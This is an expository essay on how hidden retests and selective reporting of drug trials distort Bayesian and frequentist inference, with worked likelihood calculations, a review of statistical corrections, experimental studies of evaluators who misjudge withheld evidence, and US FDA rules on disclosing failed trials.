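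The formula uses the number of other compounds and their average, but not the fact that the first compound had the highest measurement. Senn notes that this fact is irrelevant once the analyst has the rest of the data. Dawid's argument therefore still holds in the hierarchical model, provided that the analyst sees all the data, and the harm comes from hiding the other compounds.

Senn's second simulation shows the size of the harm. He generated 1,000 classes of ten compounds, with γ² = 0.5 and noise of variance 4. He picked a random compound from half the classes and the best-measured one from the other half, then plotted true effects against measured ones. The two groups fell on clearly different lines, whereas with unrelated compounds they had fallen on practically the same line. The plot uses only the chosen compound's own measurement, which is all an evaluator has when a sponsor hides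 the other nine. In Senn's set-up, a compound that measured 3.3 has an average true effect of 0.66 if it was picked at random, but only about 0.42 if it was the best of ten. A random compound that measures this high probably comes from a good class. But the best of ten compounds from an ordinary class measures 3.3 on average, so a winner with that score is little evidence of a good class.

Statisticians who analyse trials with several treatment arms already use the losing arms in this way. *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials* covers trials that begin with several treatments and continue with the best one. Its methods pull the winner's estimate towards the average of all the treatments, and some also estimate how much the treatments differ, which γ² represents in Senn's model. Some people may object to adjusting a prior with the trial's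 own data, as the paper notes. A more practical limitation is that outsiders can't use these methods if the sponsor reports only the winning arm.

Senn found his solution a little disturbing. The choice of γ² makes no difference for a single compound, so an evaluator may never have thought about it, but it can be crucial once there is a second. An evaluator can learn very little from two compounds about how similar the members of a class are. The class may also resemble other classes, in which case the model would need another level.

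A company that has run many experiments can use them to estimate the quality of its pool. Mudd and colleagues estimate the typical spread of true effects at Meta from a curated set of earlier experiments, then use it to shrink each new result. They also let the amount of shrinkage depend on the result, in case the estimated pool is wrong. If the noise and the typical spread both have variance 1, a fixed prior reduces a measured effect of 10 to 5, while their method reduces it only to 9.6. This avoids heavily shrinking real breakthroughs that the past record gave no reason to expect. An outside evaluator could use this approach only with a record that included the sponsor's failures.

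### Why vague priors fail

An evaluator who knows nothing about the pool might use a vague prior, one that treats a very wide range of effects as about equally likely. Without selection, this is usually harmless because the data soon outweigh the prior. Rasines and Young use an example of Dawid's to explain why it goes wrong under selection. An analyst measures one effect with noise of variance 1 and reports it only if the measurement is above zero. The prior is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation λ (lambda), and the usual estimate is the measurement times λ² / (1 + λ²). This estimate is half the measurement when λ = 1 and 99% of it when λ = 10.

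The prior with a large λ makes a strong assumption about the size of the effect, although it is meant to express ignorance. At λ = 100, it puts less than 2% probability on effects between −2 and 2. Almost all the positive effects it allows are large enough to produce a report nearly every time, so selection hardly matters for them, and the analyst has in effect assumed that no correction is necessary.

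This is why the vague prior did so badly in Yekutieli's simulation, where its 95% intervals contained the true value for only 65% of the 932 selected effects. Across all 100,000 effects, most of them tiny compared with the noise, the intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. The selected effects were under 1% of the total but accounted for 6.6% of the intervals that missed the true value.

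One of the selected effects had a measurement of 3.40. The vague prior gives an estimate of 3.40 with an interval from 1.44 to 5.36, so the effect appears clearly positive. The prior that actually generated the effects gives 1.68, with an interval from −0.11 to 4.20. Yekutieli recommends that an analyst with only a vague prior divide by the selection probability, even if the effects are separate draws from a pool. For this measurement the division gives 1.88, close to 1.68, and across all 932 selected effects the corrected intervals contained the true value 96% of the time.

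The damage is smaller when the threshold is less strict. In the simulated clinical trials in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, the usual 95% intervals contained the true effect in 90% of the trials with statistically significant results, and Bayesian intervals with a fitted prior contained it in 95%. The usual estimates overstated the size of the effect in these trials, while the Bayesian estimates had almost no bias.

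A confident prior can fail in the same way if it is too optimistic. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* describes a method by Hughes and Pocock for trials that stop early, which combines the data with a prior set at the start. They warned that an over-optimistic prior would produce little or no shrinkage, and that the method "works best in the hands of prior specifiers who are realists by nature." This is a reason for evaluators not to take the prior from the sponsor. In a comment on Senn's 2013 article, Dawid wrote that selection can enormously inflate the influence of the prior, and that a prior chosen for convenience may lead to conclusions "you simply should not believe".

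### Whether to correct every time

Rasines and Young advise analysts to use the corrected posterior by default, partly because it can be hard to tell whether one drug was retested or many were tested once. They also argue more generally by splitting the evidence into two stages. The evaluator first learns that a result was good enough to show, and then learns what it was. Selection can distort only the first stage, and dividing by the selection probability removes that stage and leaves the second.

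The correction is safe, but it discards most of the evidence if the first stage holds most of it, and all of the evidence from a bare pass, which has no second stage. Applied to each drug in the rich-or-poor example, it returns the evaluator's estimate to 15.5%, although the right answer is 51% if every test was of a different drug.

The correction can also be too large when the prior is vague. Suppose Yekutieli's measurement of 3.40 had been selected by a rule that accepts only large positive results, instead of his original rule, which accepted large results in either direction. The corrected estimate would then be −2.87, with an interval from −15.41 to 3.91. Under this correction, an effect of −5.87 is no less plausible than one of 3.40, because a sponsor that kept testing such a harmful drug would eventually get a result of 3.40, even though it would need several billion billion tests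 before any result passed.

Rasines and Young prove that a flat prior always overcorrects when the analyst reports only results above some threshold. They propose a prior that depends on the selection rule and gives less weight to effects that would rarely have led to a report. In one of their calculations, the true effect is slightly negative and the analyst reports only positive averages. An upper limit that should exceed the true effect 95% of the time did so 74% of the time with the flat prior and 94% with theirs. An evaluator who has no real knowledge of the drug and follows their advice would change the prior as well as the likelihood.

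Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, asks whether the claim in its title is true. He considers an analyst who knows exactly which results would lead to a report and derives the posterior from the joint distribution of effects and data given that a report occurs. This changes the likelihood and gives a different posterior from the usual one. Harville shows that the analyst can equally treat the change as an adjustment to the prior.

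The rich-or-poor example shows that the correction can be applied to either the likelihood or the prior without changing the answer. Dividing the prior for each drug by its chance of passing lowers it from 15.5% to 1.1%. If the evaluator then takes the pass at face value, the ratio of 16 brings the probability back up to 15.5%. Dividing the prior for each pool by its chance of producing a pass lowers the probability of a rich pool from 50% to 17%, and so the prior for a drug to 6%. Taking the pass at face value then gives 51%. The evaluator still has to decide whether the sponsor was retesting a drug or a pool, because the answer is 15.5% for a drug and 51% for a pool.

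All these corrections require a known selection rule. García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, restrict their methods to rules that the analyst knows very precisely, and call inference with a completely unknown rule ill-posed. A good result from a modest drug under a strict selection rule can look exactly like one from an excellent drug with no selection, and a reader cannot tell them apart from the disclosed data alone.

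## Calculating the posterior when the number of hidden tests is unknown

García Rasines and Young are right that nobody can correct for a selection rule that could be anything, but an evaluator usually knows something about the sponsor. Drug trials are slow and expensive, and suitable patients may be scarce, so only some numbers of tests are plausible.

In the same-drug case, the evaluator can calculate the likelihood ratio by listing the combinations of disclosure rule and test budget that the sponsor might have had and giving each a probability. For each combination, the evaluator works out the chance of seeing exactly these results from a working drug and from a useless one. Averaging each chance over the combinations, weighted by their probabilities, gives the two numbers in the ratio.

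### A sponsor with one test or ten

Suppose the sponsor had money for either one test or ten, and the evaluator considers each equally likely. The sponsor would stop at the first pass and show only that result. A working drug passes at least once 80% of the time with one test and almost always with ten, an average of 90%. A useless drug passes at least once 5% of the time with one test and 40% of the time with ten, an average of 22.6%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.226, or about 4, so a shown pass raises the probability that the drug works from 10% to 31%.

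When the budget is unknown, the posterior is the average of the answers for the two known budgets, 64% for one test and 22% for ten, weighted by the probability of each budget given the pass. A sponsor with ten tests gets a pass for 46% of its drugs, and a sponsor with one test for only 12.5%, so seeing a pass raises the probability of the larger budget from 50% to 79%. Weighting the 64% by 21% and the 22% by 79% gives a posterior of 31%. A simple average would give 43%, which is too high because it ignores what the pass reveals about the budget.

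| Chance of a ten-test budget before the pass | Chance after the pass | Chance the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 64% |
| 10% | 29% | 52% |
| 25% | 55% | 41% |
| 50% | 79% | 31% |
| 90% | 97% | 23% |
| 100% | 100% | 22% |

An evaluator's confidence in the drug falls most with the first suspicions of retesting. It drops 12 percentage points when suspicion rises from zero to 10%, but only about one point when suspicion rises from 90% to certainty. Checking a sponsor who seems honest is therefore more useful than investigating one who almost certainly retested.

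Using the average budget instead of the full list can also give the wrong answer. Here the average is five or six tests, which happens to give about the right one. If the possible budgets were one and 100 tests, the correct figure would be 16%, but using the average of about 50 would give 11%.

The calculation also assumes that the budget is unrelated to whether the drug works. A sponsor with some private knowledge might spend more on its better drugs. If it paid for ten tests on 80% of its working drugs but on only 20% of its useless ones, a drug with a shown pass would have a 47% chance of working.

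### First pass, best result or every pass

Suppose the evaluator knows that a sponsor could run up to five tests of one drug. The sponsor might stop at the first pass and show it, or run all five tests and show the best result. Under either rule, the sponsor will have a pass to show unless all five tests fail. So if the evaluator learns only that the shown test was a pass, the chance that the drug works is 33% under both rules.

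A third sponsor runs all five tests and shows every pass. The evaluator can subtract the number of passes from five to get the number of failures, then multiply the prior odds by 16 for each pass and by 0.21 for each failure.

| Passes shown | Naive evaluator | Evaluator who knows there were five tests and that every pass is shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 97% | 21% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95% |

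The sponsor has hidden the failures, but the evaluator can reconstruct the full record, as Yudkowsky's listener did with the ten coin flips, so no further correction is needed. The same single pass gives a posterior of 33% under the other two rules, where there could have been fewer failures.

The evaluator needs both facts, though. Suppose the sponsor shows every pass but the budget is again equally likely to be one test or ten. A single pass now means a 20% chance that the drug works. This is lower than the 31% for a sponsor who stops at the first pass, because a working drug would almost certainly have passed more than once in ten tests. A second pass would rule out the budget of one test and so reveal eight failures, and the chance that the drug works would fall to about one in 9,000. The naive evaluator's estimate would instead rise from 64% to 97%.

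Without any idea of the number of tests, even a long list of passes is worthless. Suppose the evaluator thinks every doubling of the number of tests N equally likely, which means a prior on N proportional to 1/N. If s is the chance of passing one test, the chance of seeing k passes is proportional to

the sum over N of (1/N) × C(N, k) × sᵏ × (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = 1/k

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests from N. The pass rate s has dropped out, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whether the sponsor shows one pass or ten. A useless drug needs 16 times as many tests to collect the same number of passes, and this evaluator finds the larger number just as plausible. Mandel and Rinott give a formula for several selected results from one drug that leads to the same place by another route: it divides by the selection probability once for each result. If a sponsor retests without limit until it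 has three passes and shows those, the ratio is 16³ / 16³, or 1 again.

### What a result far beyond the threshold adds

A sponsor usually shows the size of a result as well as the fact that it passed. To use the size, the evaluator needs a model of the measurements. Suppose results, measured in standard errors, follow a bell curve centred on 0 for a useless drug and on 2.49 for a working one. A pass threshold of 1.64 then gives the usual pass rates of 5% and 80%.

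The ratio of 16 is an average over all passes. A result at the threshold is 2.7 times as likely from a working drug as from a useless one, while a result of 3 is 79 times as likely. The table shows how the chance that the drug works depends on the size of the result.

| Result shown | One test, reported either way | First pass, at most ten tests | First pass, no limit | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
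| 1.64 | 23% | 4% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| 2 | 42% | 10% | 4% | Under 0.01% |
| 3 | 90% | 58% | 35% | 25% |
| 4 | 99% | 94% | 87% | 98% |

Even with unlimited retesting, a first passing result of 4 raises the probability that the drug works to 87%. The sponsor would have stopped at any pass, and only about one in 1,600 first passes by useless drugs reaches 4, compared with one in 12 by working drugs.

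The rules of showing the first pass and showing the best result were equivalent for a bare pass, but they now differ a great deal. A working drug is very unlikely to have a best result of only 2 in ten tests, because it exceeds 2 in more than two-thirds of its tests. A best result of 4 is about what ten tests of a working drug should produce. It is also better evidence than a first pass of 4 from a sponsor with the same limit, because that sponsor tests a useless drug eight times on average and a working one 1.25 times, while a sponsor following the best-of-ten rule tests both ten times.

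These figures assume that the bell curve is accurate far from its centre. Under that curve, a useless drug scores 4 about once in 30,000 tests, but data errors, or trials in which patients could tell who got the drug, may well be more common. An evaluator should therefore trust the 99% in the table less than the 58%.

The extra weight given to a large result also depends on the sponsor being willing to report a small one. If the sponsor had privately decided to retest without limit until a result reached 4, a reported 4 would leave only a 5% chance that the drug works. If the sponsor could afford only ten tests, that chance would be 99%, because a useless drug would almost never reach 4 in ten tries. A private threshold is therefore mainly a concern when retesting costs almost nothing.

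Ryan Giordano's *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (2025) gives an extreme case of the private threshold. It treats p-hacking, the practice of trying different data or analyses until one gives the desired result, as a form of censoring, where some values never reach the analyst. In its example, the measurements have noise of variance 0.1 and the prior is very wide. A dishonest assistant repeats the experiment until a measurement lands in a narrow window around 20 and reports only that one. A naive analyst concludes that the true effect is about 20. But the assistant would have reported a value near 20 whatever the true effect was, so the correct likelihood is the same for every effect and the posterior equals the prior.

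The result is right for the same-drug case, but Giordano starts by giving each measurement its own independent parameter, like the separate jelly bean colours in a well-known cartoon about p-hacking. The derivation then divides by the chance of landing in the window given a single θ, which is correct only if all the measurements share that θ. If each colour has its own effect, and the prior describes those effects accurately, the naive conclusion is correct, because the assistant most likely stopped at a colour whose effect is near 20. Stopping at a colour with no effect would require a measurement 63 standard deviations from the truth.

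### Whether the experimenter's intentions matter

All these calculations depend on what the sponsor would have done if the results had been different. This seems to contradict a common claim that Bayesians can ignore an experimenter's intentions. Yudkowsky's *Beautiful Probability* defends the claim with an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Two researchers give the same treatment to patients in different hospitals. One planned to treat exactly 100 patients. The other had staked his reputation on the treatment and meant to continue until the cure rate was definitely above 60%. Both stop after 100 patients with 70 cures, and neither would falsify data. Yudkowsky argues that the evidence is the same because the researchers' private thoughts did not affect the patients.

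The mathematics supports him. If the true cure rate is p, the probability of a particular sequence with 70 cures and 30 failures is p⁷⁰ × (1 − p)³⁰, whichever researcher was in charge. A cure rate of 70% is 8.7 times as likely as one of 60% to produce that sequence. The second researcher's plan requires that the results trigger a stop at patient 100 and not earlier. But whether a given sequence meets that requirement doesn't depend on the true cure rate, so the plan cannot change the ratio.

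The philosopher Samuel Fletcher calls this the stopping rule principle. In *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (2023), he splits the probability of the data into one factor for the observations and another for the decision to stop. A Bayesian can ignore the plan for when to stop if the second factor doesn't depend on the hypothesis and the choice of plan is unrelated to whether the hypothesis is true. A frequentist can't ignore the plan, because the p-value depends on it. In one of Fletcher's examples, a biologist catches 12 fruit flies, nine with white eyes and three with red, and tests whether the two colours are equally common. The p-value is 0.07 if the plan was to catch 12 flies, and 0.03 if it was to continue until three had red eyes.

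Edwards, Lindman and Savage made the Bayesian case to psychologists in 1963. In a passage Fletcher quotes, they told researchers that "You may stop when tired, when interrupted by your telephone" or when the money runs out. Likewise, in the running example, the posterior after four failures followed by a pass is 0.35% whether the sponsor had planned to run five tests or to stop at the first pass.

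Full reporting also limits a sponsor's chance of making a useless drug look effective by testing it repeatedly. Suppose the sponsor reports every test and plans to stop when the combined likelihood ratio reaches 16. Its chance of ever reaching 16 is at most one in 16, however long it continues. This is because each record that reaches 16 is at least 16 times as likely with a working drug, and the probabilities of those records for a working drug can't add up to more than 100%. A sponsor that could hide its failures would be certain to reach 16 if it kept testing.

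Some statisticians were uncomfortable with the principle even when all the data were disclosed. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), a discussion among statisticians, Peter Armitage agreed that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule but counted this against Bayesian methods. He felt that a researcher who deliberately stopped when the data were far enough from a hypothesis would mislead anyone who didn't know it. His worry is justified for a vague prior. A researcher measuring an effect of exactly zero can add patients until the average is two standard errors above zero, which is certain to happen eventually. With a flat prior, the posterior probability of a positive effect is then 98%. A prior that assigns substantial probability to no effect gives the kind of protection described above.

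Fletcher rejects the principle more generally because it can give equal weight to experiments that differ greatly in how often they would support a false hypothesis. He expects committed supporters to accept this consequence. The supporters seem to be right if an evaluator wants the probability that a particular drug works, provided the prior is reasonable and the record is complete.

Jaynes's example assumes that the record is complete. One commenter on *Beautiful Probability* points out that the difference in plans is irrelevant only because we are promised that neither researcher would falsify data, and that nobody can be certain of this in practice. Another commenter gives two examples of hidden tests. In the first, 19 more researchers are still testing the same treatment, each with a million patients and a cure rate of 1%, and will never publish. These numbers are impossible, since a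 treatment that cures 1% of patients would never cure 70 out of 100. The second example is possible. A researcher treats patients in batches of 100, discards any batch with 60 cures or fewer, and calls the next batch a new study. If this researcher reports 70 cures and can repeat the process without limit, the likelihood ratio for a cure rate of 70% over one of 60% falls from 8.7 to about 4. The researcher's intentions now determine which patients the reader hears about, even though they still don't affect the patients.

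In the example with one test or ten, 29% of drugs produce a pass to show. An informed evaluator who knows that testing took place raises their belief to 31% for those drugs and lowers it to 1.4% for the rest, so their average belief stays at the original 10%. A naive evaluator raises their belief to 64% after seeing a pass and keeps it at 10% when the sponsor is silent, so their average belief rises to 26%. The sponsor can therefore make the naive evaluator too optimistic on average without saying anything false.

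Giordano thinks the older Bayesian literature encouraged the confusion by treating informative stopping rules as a curiosity. Edwards, Lindman and Savage illustrated such a rule with a naturalist who tries to count the lions drinking at a watering hole but is chased away by lions before any can drink. They admitted they would have avoided a facetious example "had we been able to think of a serious one," and Giordano offers p-hacking as a serious example.

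Giordano explains Edwards, Lindman and Savage's claim by noting that they considered only stopping criteria that are sure to be met eventually. But that condition doesn't seem to be what protects the reader. A sponsor who retests one drug without limit is also sure to get a pass, yet the pass alone is worthless as evidence. Their claim was about the whole sequence of data, while Giordano's assistant hands over only the last result.

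In *Posterior-Hacking* (2014), the psychologist Uri Simonsohn simulated experiments on treatments with no effect to measure how much selective reporting helps a researcher get past a Bayesian threshold. He compared two standards, a p-value below 0.01 and a Bayes factor above 3. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which the alternative to "no effect" is usually spread over a range of possible effects. The simulated researcher could add ten participants per group to an initial 20, choose among three outcome measures, drop an experimental condition and remove outliers.

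| Methods used | False findings with p < 0.01 | False findings with Bayes factor > 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding participants only | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| All four methods | 20.1% | 20.8% |

The two standards were almost equally easy to beat. The first row doesn't conflict with the stopping-rule argument, because a researcher who goes from 20 participants to 30 can still report all 30. Most of the increase comes from the other methods, which leave results out. If a useless treatment passes the threshold 20.8% of the time, then learning only that a study passed gives a likelihood ratio of at most 4.8, even if every effective treatment passes too. That would raise a 10% prior to no more than 35%.

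Simonsohn also reanalysed a deliberately absurd experiment in which he and two colleagues appeared to show that listening to the song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made undergraduates 1.4 years younger. They got this result by checking the data as they came in, dropping a condition and picking a convenient control variable. The Bayesian interval supported the effect about as strongly as the conventional one did. A sceptical prior would have led him to reject the claim anyway, but few drug trials test anything so implausible. Simonsohn quotes a warning from a Bayesian textbook by Andrew Gelman and colleagues that a full definition of the observed data "should include information on how the observed values arose".

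Hitzig and Stegenga (2020), in *The Problem of New Evidence*, express that advice as a calculation. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is the prior multiplied by P(E|H) / P(E), where P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. They argue that p-hacking changes the correct description of E, and therefore both probabilities. In their example, a scientist finds no benefit from a heart drug overall, then tries subgroups until young men appear to benefit. E should then be described as a positive result in one of several analyses, which is less surprising than a positive result in a group chosen beforehand.

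In the running example, changing the description from "the only test passed" to "at least one of up to ten tests passed" lowers P(E|H) / P(E) from 6.4 to 2.2, which gives the same posteriors as before, 64% and 22%. Hitzig and Stegenga say that p-hacking can sometimes strengthen the support for a hypothesis, if it raises P(E|H) proportionally more than P(E). This can't happen when a sponsor repeats the same test and reveals only that one attempt passed, because extra attempts always raise a useless drug's chance of passing proportionally more than a working drug's.

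Hitzig and Stegenga also consider an objection that the vaguer description throws information away. An evaluator facing hidden tests may have no more precise description to use, because "at least one passed" may be all there is to know. A plan written in advance can make the description more precise even if the researcher later departs from it. Hitzig and Stegenga point out that comparing the plan with the published work may put an upper limit on how much p-hacking took place, whereas without a plan there is no limit. If a plan convinced the evaluator that the sponsor had run at most two tests, a shown pass would mean at least a 52% chance that the drug works, even if the sponsor had hidden any failure. They leave open how to deal with researchers who write plans only to appear transparent.

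## How people misread results that were chosen for them

Economists have tested how close real people come to the ideal of the informed evaluator. They pay volunteers to play the sponsor or the evaluator in games of chance where the right answer is known. Most groups of evaluators adjust for selection in the right direction but by too little, and some people don't adjust at all.

### Why a sceptical evaluator should see everything

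In theory, an evaluator may not need to force a sponsor to disclose results. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued this in separate papers in 1981. Their argument assumes that the evaluator knows the sponsor has a result, and that the sponsor can hide it but not forge it.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which an urn is equally likely to be red or yellow and contains balls lettered A to D.

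| Letter | Share of balls in a red urn | Share of balls in a yellow urn | Chance the urn is red after one such ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% | 82% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 56% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| D | 10% | 45% | 18% |

The sponsor draws one ball and either shows it or stays silent. The evaluator then states a probability that the urn is red, and the higher that probability, the more the sponsor earns.

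Suppose the evaluator learns nothing from silence and keeps the chance of a red urn at 50%. Sponsors with a C or a D will then keep quiet, since showing the ball would lower that estimate. An evaluator who realises this knows that a silent sponsor has a C or a D, and lowers the estimate to 30%. A sponsor with a C now does better by showing it and getting 44%. Only sponsors with a D are still silent, so the evaluator's estimate for a silent sponsor falls to 18%, and sponsors with a D gain nothing by hiding the ball. Economists call this process unravelling.

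When a result can only be a pass or a fail, unravelling takes one step, because the sponsor would show a pass and the evaluator can therefore treat silence as a fail. This is why silence lowered the probability that the drug works to 2.3% when the evaluator knew there had been one test. The same reasoning applies to several tests of one drug if the evaluator knows how many there were and the sponsor is free to show them all.

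The argument fails if the evaluator can't tell whether the sponsor has a result to show, as in a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985. Suppose half the sponsors in the urn game never drew a ball. Even if every sponsor with a D hides it, the chance of a red urn after silence is 43%, because most silent sponsors never drew. A sponsor with a D does better by hiding it, since showing it would give only 18%. A sponsor with a C gets 44% by showing it, slightly more than by staying silent, so unravelling stops there and the worst results stay hidden. In the running example, if there was an even chance that the sponsor had tested the drug, the drug has a 6.4% chance of working when the sponsor is silent. The evaluator could treat all silence as failure, but would then be wrong about the drugs that nobody had tested.

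A sponsor that shows one pass and hides four failures benefits from the evaluator's doubt about whether there were other tests. That doubt can also hurt sponsors. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) analyse a sponsor that publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and choose which to disclose. Only the sponsor knows how many more it can run. If the evaluator is uncertain enough about that number, and the sponsor would be tempted to use the extra tests, the sponsor always does worse than if it could bind itself to the announced experiment.

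### Too much trust in silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument with a simple game between a sender and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react. Those expectations were accurate on average, so hiding bad news was a sensible response to receivers who trusted them too much.

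Farina and colleagues found the same pattern with their urns. They recruited 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University, who each played 30 rounds in a fixed role with a new partner each round. The analysis uses the last 15 rounds, when the players had some experience. In the one-ball version, sponsors should have shown the ball at least 78% of the time but did so only 66% of the time. Evaluators who saw no ball overestimated the chance of a red urn by about 10 percentage points, given what silent sponsors were actually hiding, compared with only 5 points for evaluators who saw one.

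Farina and Leccese (2025) found that senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could report on two attributes of a product or person instead of one, so sponsors may hide less when they have more to report.

### Numbers that never come to mind

An evaluator who has seen some good results may not notice that others are missing, whereas one who has seen none at least has a reason to wonder why. Enke (2020) studied this in *What You See Is All There Is*, using an estimation task at the University of Bonn. A computer draws six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and the participant estimates their average. The participant first sees one number and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. The computer then shows all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 that the participant guessed, adding others at random if there are fewer than three. Participants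 knew these rules and had to answer questions about them correctly before starting.

In one round, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and including them lowers the estimate to 110. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers and two 70s, and their average answer was 109.8. The average answer was 119.4 among the 74 people who had to work out the 70s for themselves.

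That is about halfway between the right answer and the naive one, but few people consistently gave halfway answers. Across three versions of the task, 53% of participants used the same approach in at least three of their eight estimates. Of these, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. The rest were inconsistent, though they also tended to ignore the missing numbers. If guideline panels are similar, a panel's average error may hide a split between members who have thought about hidden trials and members who haven't.

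People might ignore the missing numbers because the correction is difficult, or because they never think of them. To separate these explanations, Enke ran a version in which the computer drew eight numbers and showed four at random. With no selection to correct for, participants only had to count each missing number as 100, the average of all possible draws. They still ignored the missing numbers about as much as before. In another version, an on-screen note reminded participants about the numbers they couldn't see, which cut the error roughly in half. Both results suggest that many people hadn't thought of the missing numbers.

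People ignored missing numbers more when the arithmetic was harder. In two versions of the task, Enke looked only at rounds where every missing number had to be a 70. The visible numbers might be four 130s in one version, and 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the other. The median participant corrected fully for the missing 70s when the visible numbers were all 130s. People ignored the 70s substantially more when the visible numbers were harder to work with, even though they spent longer on the task. Apparently, the effort they put into the visible numbers left them less for thinking about the missing ones.

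### The best of fifty draws

The urn game is closer to retesting one drug when the sponsor draws 10 or 50 balls from the same urn and may show only one. The urn represents the drug, each ball represents a test, and the sponsor shows the best result. If sponsors always do this, there is an 82% chance that the urn is red when the sponsor draws one ball and shows an A. The chance falls to 60% with ten balls and 50% with fifty. With fifty balls, even a yellow urn produces at least one A 99.5% of the time.

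Evaluators knew how many balls the sponsor had drawn. After seeing an A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when the sponsor had drawn one ball, which is the correct figure for an unselected result, and at 64% when the sponsor had drawn fifty. Farina and colleagues also compared evaluators' answers with the best possible response to what sponsors actually did. For the same letter, evaluators lowered their estimates by 17 to 19 points when there were 10 or 50 balls, about two-thirds of the 26 to 29 points by which they should have lowered them.

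The comparison with actual behaviour matters because some sponsors were more honest than the theory predicts. When sponsors could show three of fifty balls, 17% of them showed their best letters if the urn was red but not if it was yellow, when they often showed their worst. They earned 51 points a round, against 65 for the sponsors who nearly always showed their best. An evaluator shouldn't expect similar honesty from a company whose revenue depends on approval.

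Overall, the evaluators' mistakes about selected balls were about as large as their mistakes about silence. But selection was far more common. Sponsors with 10 or 50 balls nearly always showed as many as the rules allowed, so a rule against silence would have changed little in those games. When sponsors showed three of fifty balls, the correlation between the colour of the urn and the evaluators' estimates was only 0.15. The best possible use of the same balls would have achieved 0.39.

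Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of fully naive and fully informed evaluators would produce the pattern of errors they found, which fits the two groups in Enke's data. But their evaluators had an easier task than a regulator does. The experimenters fixed and announced the number of balls so that wrong guesses about it couldn't explain the mistakes. A sponsor couldn't draw another ball after seeing a bad one, so evaluators never had to guess how often that had happened.

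### Choosing where to run the test

A sponsor with inside knowledge can also select before the test, by running the test where it expects a good result. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested a model of this by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen. In their game, a project consists of two bins of 50 balls. Each bin is all red or all blue, with equal probability, and every red ball is worth a point. A researcher opens one bin in front of the evaluator, who then chooses between the value of the whole project and a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points.

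In the first half of each session, researchers chose which bin to open blindly. In the second half, they privately saw the colour of one bin before choosing. Their best strategy was to open that bin if it was red and the other one if it was blue, and they did so 84% of the time. If a researcher always does this, a project with an open red bin is worth 67 points on average, compared with 75 with a blind choice, and a project with an open blue bin is worth 0, compared with 25.

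The informed and naive evaluators therefore disagree only when a red bin is shown and the sure payment is 70, or when a blue bin is shown and the payment is 10. In both situations, an informed evaluator should accept the project if the researcher chose blindly and reject it if the researcher had inside information. A naive evaluator would accept it either way.

| Bin on show and sure payment | Researcher played by | Accepted, blind choice | Accepted, inside information |
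|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 70 points | a person | 51% | 46% |
| Red, 70 points | a computer | 65% | 46% |
| Blue, 10 points | a person | 60% | 43% |
| Blue, 10 points | a computer | 88% | 37% |

With 18 evaluators in each group, only the changes in the computer rows were statistically significant. The rows for human researchers are also harder to interpret, because the researchers departed from the best strategy 16% of the time. A project showing a blue bin was therefore worth about 12 points on average, so accepting it instead of 10 points was not a mistake. Accepting a project showing a red bin instead of 70 points was a mistake, but it lost evaluators only about one point. The computer always followed the strategy, so a blue bin meant the project was worthless. Evaluators still gave up 10 points for it 37% of the time, which is the clearest error in the experiment.

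These errors let researchers profit from inside information. When the sure payment was 70, inside information raised their chance of acceptance from 29% to 34%, although informed evaluators would have rejected every project. Evaluators lost about 1.6 points on average at that payment, but they gained two or three points at the lower payments because a researcher's choice of bin can also reveal useful information.

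### What feedback and reminders changed

Enke gave one group of 75 people six extra rounds before the main task and told them the true average after every two rounds. In the main task, they still ignored the missing numbers as much as everyone else. But in many versions of the urn game, evaluators became more sceptical over the 30 rounds, although they were still too optimistic at the end. The number of rounds may partly explain the difference, but the feedback also differed. Enke's participants learned the true average without seeing the missing numbers, whereas the evaluators in the urn game saw every ball the sponsor could have shown.

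People who judge drugs usually get worse feedback than either group. It may take years to find out how well a drug works, and the hidden trials may never be disclosed. A reminder is more practical because it doesn't require this information.

These results don't show how large professional regulators' errors would be. Enke's participants spent under a minute on each estimate, while a regulator has months, employs statisticians and can demand missing results. Participants with better school grades also ignored the missing numbers less, so trained assessors may do better than the average volunteer. But participants had only a few numbers to read and were told the exact rule for choosing them, which a regulator has to guess. If complicated data distract professionals in the same way, a long application could make hidden trials easier to overlook. An assessment form could copy Enke's reminder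 by asking how many other tests of the drug the sponsor might have run, though finding out whether that helps would require a study with real assessors.

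## Judging a drug application that counts successful trials

A sponsor that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report its failed trials to the regulator. The application rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, require a description and analysis of every controlled clinical study pertinent to the proposed use. If the sponsor abandoned a study or hasn't finished it, the application must still include the protocol and a brief account of the results. The sponsor must also submit any other relevant information it has from any source, including trials of the drug for other uses and unpublished papers.

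Sponsors can describe efficacy results more briefly for studies that don't appear to support the drug, under an FDA guideline covered in Pink Sheet's *FDA Clinical Guideline on NDA Statistical Section Allows Brief Reports*. The agency still knows that these studies took place, and it can demand more data. Evaluators who never learn of the failed studies are mostly outside the agency.

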